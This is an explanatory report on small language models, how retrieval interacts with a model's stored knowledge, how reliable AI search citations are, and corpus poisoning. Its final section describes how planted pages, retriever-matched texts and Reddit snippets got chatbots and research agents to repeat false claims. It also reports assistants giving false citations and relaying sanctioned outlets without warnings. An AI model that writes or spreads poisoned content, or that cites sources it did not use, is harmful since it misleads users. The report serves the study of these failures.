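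Li's results for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks for each token, are more informative. The total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores on factual questions, while the number used for each token explained 41%. Knowing facts therefore seems to depend more on storage than on computation. This weakens the complaint about the kings of England, because a mixture-of-experts model already skips many of its parameters for each token, although they all still have to fit on the phone.

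### Reasoning with 3 billion parameters

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model with only 3 billion parameters can reason. They started from a small coding model. Larger models wrote several worked solutions to each training problem. The team discarded those that failed a check and trained the small model on the rest, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

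The table compares the resulting model with others on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of GPQA's science questions.

| | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
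| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 90.2% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not published | 91.7% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

In mathematics and programming, VibeThinker scores about as well as a model more than 200 times its size, but it does much worse on the science questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning fits into few parameters while broad knowledge doesn't. The developers tested VibeThinker themselves and took the other models' scores from published reports and rankings. But VibeThinker also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at problems from programming contests in April and May 2026, so leaked test questions probably don't explain its results.

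GPQA is a poor measure of stored facts, though. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker, beats it by 6 points, while GPT-OSS-20B, almost seven times as large, beats it by barely one. Li found that newer models also score higher on GPQA than older ones of the same size. Part of VibeThinker's deficit may therefore come from its training on mathematics and code.

A better sign that VibeThinker lacks facts is how little extra thinking helps it on GPQA. Xu and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times, pick out five key claims from each attempt, and check them itself. Each attempt then counted towards its answer with a weight of:

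(share of claims that passed)⁵

An attempt with four sound claims out of five has a weight of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and the method picks the answer with the highest total weight. It removed about half of the model's errors on AIME 2026 but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. More thinking can correct a reasoning error, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. Difficulty also matters, since the method removed only 18% of the errors on a set of harder olympiad problems.

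None of this shows that a model can reason without facts. VibeThinker has presumably stored the theorems and programming rules its problems require, and competition problems state nearly everything else. Advice about a lease or an illness depends much more on facts the question leaves out.

Goedecke doubts that developers can separate reasoning from knowledge, because people learn a technique from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. He also cites research by Anthropic in which large models had internal patterns for broad concepts such as "animal" or "pet", while a small model had one only for "dog". If good reasoning needs such concepts, it may also need many parameters. VibeThinker's results are evidence against this for mathematics, but not for subjects where no program can check the answer.

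Even a successful small model may depend on large ones. Karpathy told Patel that developers will need capable models to clean the training text and probably to teach the small model, much as Xu and colleagues used larger models to write solutions.

### Knowing when to look something up

Karpathy expects a billion-parameter model to search when it can't answer a factual question, because "it knows that it doesn't know". He offers no evidence for this, and the evidence from existing models is discouraging. The search agents that Wu and colleagues tested often made errors when they didn't search. A model can also recall part of a fact and invent the rest. In Li's example from May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled that a Chinese university ran a hacking contest called Hackergame but made up the names of its challenges.

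Karpathy wants a small model to keep a basic curriculum of facts rather than look everything up, because a model that is always searching "can't think in your head". A billion parameters should have room for that curriculum, even at 2 bits each. The model would still have to distinguish the facts in the curriculum from those it has to look up.

### A model trained to look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, settled this question before training began. Their models, also known as Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs), learn to look up specific details such as names, dates and places. They keep general knowledge, such as the fact that everyone has a birthplace, in their weights. The researchers built them in four steps:

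1. GPT-4o marked the specific facts in 1,000 documents by inserting lookups into the text. Each lookup has a name, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, date of birth) → 15 August 1769.
2. A smaller model, which the researchers had deliberately undertrained, helped them find and remove lookups that were badly formed, too specific or unsupported by the text.
3. Another model learned from the cleaned examples and marked up the whole training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The marked facts became a database with 54.6 million entries.
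4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the marked text but excluded the returned values from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

The loss can be written as:

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the token belongs to a returned value and 1 otherwise. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for predicting that the database will return "15 August 1769". The model still learns to write the query and to continue the sentence with the date, which by then is in its context window.

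When the finished model writes a query, a program compares the query's embedding with those of the database entries. It inserts the value of the closest entry, unless the similarity is below 0.6.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. FactScore splits a biography the model wrote into single claims and measures the share that a trusted source supports. T-REx has 11,615 statements, each with a missing word, and an answer counts as correct if that word is among the first five the model writes.

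| | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same training text | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% |

The LMLM nearly matched Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters. It also did about as well as the ordinary model on five tests of language understanding, so leaving out facts didn't noticeably harm its understanding of language.

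The comparison with Llama 2 favours the LMLM, because the LMLM was trained only on Wikipedia and tested on the kind of facts Wikipedia contains. The ordinary model of the same size is a fairer comparison, and the LMLM beat it by 18 points on biographies and 6 on T-REx. But on a stricter version of T-REx that counts only the first token, the LMLM scored 34.6%, the ordinary model 34.5% and Llama 2 44.4%. Even with a clean database, about two thirds of the claims in the LMLM's biographies lacked support.

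Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary retrieval, giving a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant Wikipedia articles. It completed 75.8% of the T-REx statements, while an LMLM of the same size completed 58.7%. On biographies, the LMLM scored higher, with 23.9% to 20.1%. The scores listed for this GPT-2 without retrieval match OpenAI's original release, not the version the researchers trained on Wikipedia, so ordinary retrieval did better on T-REx even though it probably used the weaker model. A developer who only wants a model to find short facts may not need the LMLM's special training, whose clearer advantage is that it keeps facts out of the weights.

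### Deleting a fact

This advantage matters when someone wants a fact removed. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU, a test with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They then had the model forget 5% of this material by deleting the matching entries from the database.

After the deletion, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned the material, and the model's other answers were as good as before. NPO, a leading method that changes the weights to suppress unwanted answers, made the other answers somewhat worse.

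Invented authors are an easy case, because the model can't have read about them before the experiment. The separation was less complete with real facts. When the researchers switched off the database, the LMLM trained on Wikipedia still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements. Some of these answers must be guesses from context, but Zhao and colleagues concede that some facts remain in the weights.

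### From a clean database to the web

The database also avoids most of the difficulties of the web. Each entry has one name, one relation and one value. A single model wrote both the entries and the lookups in the training text, so their wording tends to match. A web search returns whole pages, and some of them may be about a different Millbrook.

Zhao and colleagues' method does not cover long documents or questions that involve several linked facts. Their results support the assumption that the store is reliable only for a database prepared for the purpose.

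### Knowing enough to ask

Even with a perfect store of facts, a model may need some background in a field to write a good search query. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. In some places, landlords have to register deposits with an approved scheme, and a landlord who hasn't may owe the tenant money. A model with no information about such schemes won't search for them. A search agent can partly make up for this, because a general first search may turn up the term. But that takes extra searches, and it fails if the first few pages don't mention the scheme.

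A model also needs knowledge to judge an answer. If it knows roughly how many people live in Millbrook, it can reject an election result with ten times that many votes. Otherwise, it has to look up the population and then judge that page as well.

Stored knowledge can also cause errors. *When Less is More* (2026) finds that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones when they compress a text and then reconstruct it, because their own knowledge overrides unclear parts of the compressed version. This supports Karpathy's view that memory distracts a model, but every departure from the text is an error in that task, whereas a model that reads the web sometimes has to disagree with a page.

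The hardest knowledge to replace is the kind that lets a reader notice a connection nobody was looking for. Someone reading a list of the town's contractors might recognise the name of the mayor's brother-in-law. A model that doesn't know the name would have to search for links between the people on the list, and 100 names make 4,950 pairs. Altman's design could avoid these searches if the relevant documents were already in the context window, but filling the window with a trillion tokens would again cost $3 million.

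### Small and large models with the same search

If these objections are right, a large model with search should beat a small one with the same search. Few studies have tested this directly on small models from 2026. VibeThinker trails Gemini 3 Pro by 22 points on GPQA-Diamond, but Xu and colleagues report no results with search, so it is unclear how much of that gap search could close. Lyu and colleagues gained about 5 points on GPQA with PDFs from Google, but that result is a poor guide because their older model was much worse at reasoning than VibeThinker.

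In Anthropic's BrowseComp results, two larger models used the same search and filtering tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the smaller of the two, by 15 points. Opus may reason better or have a better idea of where to look, but access to the web didn't remove its lead. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, larger models also gained more accuracy from the same retrieval store.

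Goedecke therefore expects most people to keep using large models. People once said that a model as good as GPT-3.5 would be transformative if it ran on a phone. Small models have since surpassed GPT-3.5, he writes, but remain mostly toys or parts of larger systems, because large models are so much better. A small model makes more sense for a narrow task with a clean data store, such as finding an appointment in a user's email, than for answering any question from the open web.

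## What a model does when a page contradicts it, and whether its citations hold

A model with few stored facts has to rely largely on the pages it finds. A large model often has a stored answer, which the page may contradict. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers disagreements between retrieved pages. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes another kind, in which a model's stored knowledge is inconsistent and it answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

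### Why no fixed rule of trust works

Three situations can arise when a system looks something up about Millbrook:

- The page is right and the model is out of date. The weights contain the old mayor's name, while the county's results page names Okafor.
- The model is right and the page is wrong. The weights contain the correct opening year of the town hall, while a page has two digits swapped.
- Two pages disagree. One gives the final count and the other a partial count from election night.

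| | Always trust the page | Always trust the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Page right, model out of date | Correct | Names the old mayor |
| Model right, page wrong | Repeats the page's error | Correct |
| Two pages disagree | No way to choose between them | Ignores both, and is correct only if the weights happen to be |

The first two situations look the same to the model, which has one answer in its weights and another in its context window. The sensible choice depends on how reliable each of them is. Let m be the probability that the model's own answer is right and r the probability that a page of this kind is right. If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, the probability that it is the page is:

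r · (1 − m) / (r · (1 − m) + m · (1 − r))

Suppose a page contradicts the model's answer and comes from a source that is right 95% of the time (r = 0.95). If the model is 60% sure of its answer, the page has a 93% chance of being right. If the model is 99% sure, that chance drops to 16%. But if the page is an official register with an r of 0.999, the chance is 91% even when the model is 99% sure.

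The model therefore has to estimate both its own reliability and the page's. Its confidence can be badly misleading for facts that may have changed since training.

### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how six models handled the first two situations. They collected nearly 1,300 short-answer questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They then altered the answers on the pages, multiplying most of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and replacing names with others that ranged from plausible to absurd. Each model answered every question without a page, with the correct page and with the altered versions.

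One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. Without a page, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the page gave that dose, but it also switched to 45 mg when the page was altered to give that instead. When the page gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. The models generally resisted large errors better than small ones, so a slightly wrong dose could still mislead them.

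| | Adopted the page's wrong answer when its own was right | Adopted the page's right answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted corrections at about the same rate, but GPT-4o accepted twice as many errors. Opus must therefore have been better at telling corrections from errors, not just less likely to change its answers.

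The overall accuracy scores, 74% for Opus and 62% for GPT-4o, give equal weight to both columns, as if pages were wrong in half of all conflicts. Always trusting the page would then score 50%. If the page were right in 90% of conflicts, the same rule would score 90%, while the rates in the table would give Opus about 87% and GPT-4o about 85%. Opus does better than this rule only if the page is wrong in more than about one conflict in seven. These comparisons assume that a model following the rule never misreads a page. Wu, Wu and Zou warn that they included far more errors than a system would normally meet, so their rates don't measure how often chatbots repeat false pages in practice.

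The models also followed the page less often when they were more confident in the answer they gave without it. The researchers measured this confidence by the probability a model gave to the tokens of that answer. Depending on the subject, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the share of answers that followed the page by 1 to 4.5 points.

That suggests a simple correction, in which a program compares the model's confidence with and without the page and keeps the more confident answer. Because models are usually very confident when given a page, the researchers compared percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. It adopted about a third as many wrong answers from pages, but it kept four times as many of its own wrong answers. By the same arithmetic as before, the correction stops improving accuracy once pages are right in more than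 about three quarters of conflicts.

Reading more pages can give a model some protection against one bad page, but it sometimes makes the model miss the good one. With four more documents on similar topics, GPT-4o adopted the altered answer in 38% of cases instead of 58%, but Opus used the correct page in 78% of the cases where it needed it, down from 90%.

### What newer studies add

Published estimates of how often models follow a page that contradicts them vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments. In a 2021 study, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. When a later team gave models fluently written passages supporting a false answer, they followed the passage 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages in the context window, models answered from memory in less than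 3.6% of cases. Much of the variation evidently comes from how convincing the text is and how much of it there is, so no single percentage can describe how readily a model accepts what it reads.

Newer models still have this problem. *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 89.2% on questions it could answer from its weights and 33.7% when its context window contained a plausible contradiction. This shows that a model can be able to answer a question from its weights and still get it wrong when the context contradicts it. Because the drop is in accuracy on one kind of task, it isn't comparable with ClashEval's adoption rates and doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse than GPT-4o.

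*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports almost the opposite weakness. Retrieved text was least likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or that people dispute. These traits predicted resistance better than how well known a fact was. In ClashEval, models were more willing to follow the page when they were unsure, and conflicting training text might be expected to make them unsure. The studies used different questions and measured persuasion differently, which may explain the discrepancy. If the result holds for current systems, models are hardest to correct on questions with changing answers, such as who is mayor, where they most need the web.

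According to *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), the language of a question also affects which of two conflicting sources a model picks, because the question brings up what the model learned in that language. Models did best when they had learned the right answer in both languages and worst when they had learned it in neither. Two people who ask the same question, one in English and one in Finnish, could therefore get different answers from the same two pages.

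Developers have tried to correct these tendencies by adjusting a model's attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads seemed to favour the page, while others favoured memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes experiments in which these heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so adjusting one of them is not a dependable fix. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticises existing methods in general for pushing a model towards the page or towards its memory without adapting to the case at hand, which amounts to choosing one column of the first table.

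### What a citation can and can't prove

A system that retrieves web pages can't always settle a conflict, but it can show the reader where its answer came from. A model without search may still produce a plausible reference, but it generates that reference the same way it generates any other text, so the reference doesn't show where the answer came from.

Two measurements show how much a system's citations are worth:

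- Coverage: the share of claims that have a source.
- Support: the share of cited claims that their source actually backs up.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and gives links for eight of them, and the linked pages support six. Coverage, the share of claims with links, is 80%. Support, the share of linked claims that the pages back up, is 75%. A reader can confirm 6 of the 10 claims. A system could raise its coverage by attaching a loosely related link to every sentence, or raise its support by citing only the one claim it is sure of, so neither figure is very useful without the other.

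An answer can score perfectly on both and still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date, and a claim with a broken link may still be correct. Citations also help only readers who check them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### The Tow Center's test

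In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from every article. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

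The tools answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

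Many links did not lead to the original article, even when the tool had recognised it. Grok 3's citations led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts. Other tools linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL. A licensing agreement between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI.

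Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and a tool that fails at this might still answer an ordinary question from a good source. The researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results. This shows that the task was possible, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with Google, because excerpts that Google failed on were excluded. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so the right response to those excerpts was often to decline. The researchers ran each query once, and they expect many answers would differ on a second attempt.

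The 60% figure is therefore not the error rate of AI search. More generally, in February 2025 most of these tools tended to name a wrong source instead of reporting that they had found none.

### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 news questions that people actually ask. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

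| Answers with a significant problem | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31% to about 18%. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different outlet or gave no link, and 42% of its answers had no direct link to any source. The four assistants differed much less in accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

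When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations". In other cases the source supported the claim but was badly out of date. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

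The study also found knowledge conflicts in deployed assistants. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April 2025. The model probably took the date of death from a current page and the name from its weights, without reconciling the two. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis, several weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him.

The 45% figure needs as much care as the Tow Center's 60%. All 2,709 answers respond to the same 30 questions, many of them about disputed or fast-moving events. Leaving sourcing aside, the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Different questions could easily have halved or doubled the overall rate. The figure also includes missing context and unclear attribution, which depend on a journalist's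 judgement. The rate for outright inaccuracy was 20%.

The broadcasters also began each question with a request to use their own material where possible. They suspect this encouraged Gemini to name them as sources without having read their material. People who ask questions without this request would probably see fewer false attributions of this kind.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers to the BBC's questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first test to 37% in the second. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. Inaccuracy fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance with 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second. The assistants also nearly stopped refusing to answer between the two tests.

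### Relevance and reliability

ClashEval changed what a page said but not who had published it, so it can't show whether models trust a national statistics office more than a stranger's blog. The broadcasters' examples suggest that assistants often choose pages because they match the topic and then treat them all alike. Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence of why people dislike Tesla. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that, according to the broadcaster ČRo, the army's intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Journalists picked these examples, so they aren't a controlled comparison of reliable and unreliable sources, and the search engine may have selected the poor sources before the model received the results.

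Access also affects which sources appear. *Revealed*, a 2026 analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers to news questions and never cited the BBC. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited the BBC in 52.5%. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies, so the difference is weak evidence of which outlet either system treats as more trustworthy. Authorship may matter too. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) found that models cite text they wrote themselves more often than other pages of similar quality.

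Some systems find a warning but don't pass it on. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots in French for news from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. According to Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată*, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries, quotations and links. Some systems found pages that mentioned the sanctions but kept searching, and the final answers didn't always include a warning. Meta AI consistently refused. Because the testers asked for these outlets by name, the results don't measure how often such material appears in answers to ordinary questions.

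### Follow-ups in 2026

The broadcasters' figures are still cited, although the products they describe have since been replaced. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% in July 2026, more than a year after the journalists had collected the answers. A Polish research organisation repeated the study in Polish, and Markowska (2026) reports similar results in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*. These results support the claim that the problems aren't confined to a few languages, but they don't show how the newest models perform.

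In a more recent test, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, collecting roughly 7,700 answers. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known false claims. Most of the reported errors involved facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly allowance for asylum seekers that was more than a year out of date.

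Repeating the questions daily showed that a chatbot can answer correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a single run would have missed. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, several chatbots gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. These examples don't show whether the chatbots had failed to search or had ignored what they found.

Another error came when Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The arithmetic is correct, but the result, 12,210, still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A link to the official statistics would have supported both numbers Gemini started from but not its answer. Full Fact chose questions about British public life with answers that researchers can check and that often change, so its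 results, too, apply to only a small part of what people ask.

A system can avoid many of these conflicts by retrieving only from a controlled set of sources. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles and links to them. Editors have already checked these articles, so "always trust the page" is a reasonable rule, although an old article can still contradict a newer one. The team found it difficult to make the model rely on the articles rather than its general knowledge. It also replaced its first model, the fastest available, with a slower one because the first left out details. The team reports that the approach works when the articles contain the answer, but many users ask for advice on their personal situation, which news articles can't give.

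## False pages written to change AI answers

Some people publish false text to change what AI systems answer. Researchers use the term "corpus poisoning" for placing such text where a retrieval system will find it.

Writing false pages to change AI answers overlaps with the ordinary business of optimising websites. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines, an industry worth more than $80 billion a year according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). Generative engine optimisation is the same work aimed at AI answers. Earlier research cited in that paper found that authoritative wording, quotations, statistics and references can all affect whether a page appears in an answer. A bakery can optimise its page by stating its opening hours clearly or by inventing an award.

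### Being retrieved and being believed

A false page changes an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then repeats its claim, which is all that "believed" means here:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

Suppose someone publishes a page to make chatbots name a certain phone as the best of the year. Thousands of established sites review phones, so the new page might have a 1% chance of reaching the context window. If it gets there, it might have a 10% chance of changing the answer, because the reviews next to it contradict it. The page would then change 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of answers, or one in a thousand.

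Now suppose the same person claims to have won a pie-eating contest in Millbrook in 1987. If no other page mentions such a contest, the two chances might be 90% and 70%, which multiply to 63%. These figures are invented, but the example shows why questions that little has been written about are the easiest targets. No other page about the contest can take the false page's place in the context window, and nothing in the other results or the model's weights contradicts it.

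### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested this kind of attack on a fixed datastore. They chose 100 questions and a wrong answer to each, then had GPT-4 write short texts supporting the wrong answers. They made the texts resemble the questions so that the retriever would rate them highly. With five such texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. It had answered 70% correctly before the attack.

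Texts that matched the question but contained no false claim were always retrieved, but led the AI to give the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that contained the false claim but weren't adapted to the retriever did so for 69% of the questions in one set and all of the questions in another. So an attacker may not need any technical trick if the false text is closely on topic.

The 97% comes from a test that strongly favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five passages per question and the researchers planted five, so the model rarely received a genuine one. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that succeeds with a single planted text per question.

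Both attacks work only if the attacker can get text into the datastore. A company that keeps its own datastore decides what goes in, so an outsider must get text past the company or edit a source that it copies. Once the text is in, whether it is retrieved depends mainly on how closely it matches the question. Anyone can publish a page on the web, but search engines also consider signals such as which sites link to the page, and may demote it as spam. A page can match a question perfectly and never appear in the results, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about live search.

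### A hot-dog contest that never took place

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested on the live web whether he could change what chatbots tell other people. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard it could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He wrote an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself as champion.

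A false article calling its writer a hot dog eating champion took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). It described an invented championship in South Dakota and listed invented rivals alongside real colleagues who had agreed to be included. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

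Germain's topic, like the Millbrook pie contest, had no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. The experiment proves that one page on a little-known site can change an AI answer when it has no competition, but not that a blog post could change the answer to a question that thousands of pages already cover.

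Marketing firms report similar results for invented businesses. The agency Fractl got AI models to recommend a fictional company in 100% of test runs in the worst case, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). About half of the recommended brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice, so a false page that works in one conversation may fail in the next. Firms like Fractl make money from online visibility, so they have some interest in showing that it can be changed.

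### Thirteen words on someone else's page

It is easier to get text into search results by commenting on a popular page than by creating a new website, because the popular page already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied this by asking three open-source research agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel a subscription or where to eat in Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The agents also retrieved some pages repeatedly, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions.

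For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that had come up most often. They used a program to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to that page's snippet, so they didn't post anything on the page itself. The added words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca.

| | Page retrieved | Invented name in the report, if retrieved | Invented name in all reports |
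|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding, because the name appeared in a report only when the agent had retrieved the altered snippet.

Altering three pages instead of one raised Co-STORM's retrieval rate only from 60.6% to 66.1%. If all three pages had been equally common and had turned up independently, the rate would have been 1 − 0.394³ ≈ 94%. The extra pages were presumably retrieved less often than the first, or for the same questions.

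Obscure subjects are the easiest targets for someone writing a new page, but a planted comment needs a subject with a popular thread. Comments worked best on subjects people discuss a lot, such as dating apps. On supplements for building muscle or losing weight, hardly any forum page came up repeatedly, so the agents almost never retrieved the planted text.

The systems also repeated some false claims more often than others. When it had retrieved the snippet, Co-STORM named an invented roadside assistance service in 67% of reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 30%. For STORM, the figures were 100% and 0%. These figures are rough because each topic had only about 16 questions. On the questions about cancelling Comcast, a cable service, Co-STORM's rate was 41% in one experiment and 72% in another, although the planted texts were about the same length.

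404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* drew wide attention to the study, but the title overstates the evidence. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model. The simulation also assumed that the search engine would show the planted words in its snippet and that no moderator would delete them first. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted text at the end, that text made up less than 4% of what they read. The invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which they had retrieved the text.

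The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without putting false text on the real web, so they could only count citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, while OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4%. The two products may therefore differ greatly in their exposure to false text, though a page can influence an answer without being cited.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then asked Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from such forums. The system retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

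### Fake shops in shopping advice

In September 2026, the brand-protection firm Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and whether the brands had regional websites, and collected 6,795 answers. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. One of the brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client, as Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) points out. The Verge was the first to report the results, in November.

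Of the 718 domains that Podqi flagged as risky, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were merely inactive, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). An inactive domain can't take a shopper's money, although a fraudster could register it later. The share of answers that would have led a shopper to a working fake shop must therefore be lower than these rates, possibly much lower.

Of the chatbot answers that showed a scam site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% included a warning (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). ChatGPT warned users in 24% of such cases and Perplexity in only 2% (Clubic, *Chatbots IA*).

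The pattern fits the rule about missing pages. Questions about regional websites produced risky sites in 16% of answers, the highest rate of any question. About 40 of the brands had no local shop, so there was no genuine page to answer the question, but there were fake addresses containing a country's name. Large brands had half as many problems as small ones.

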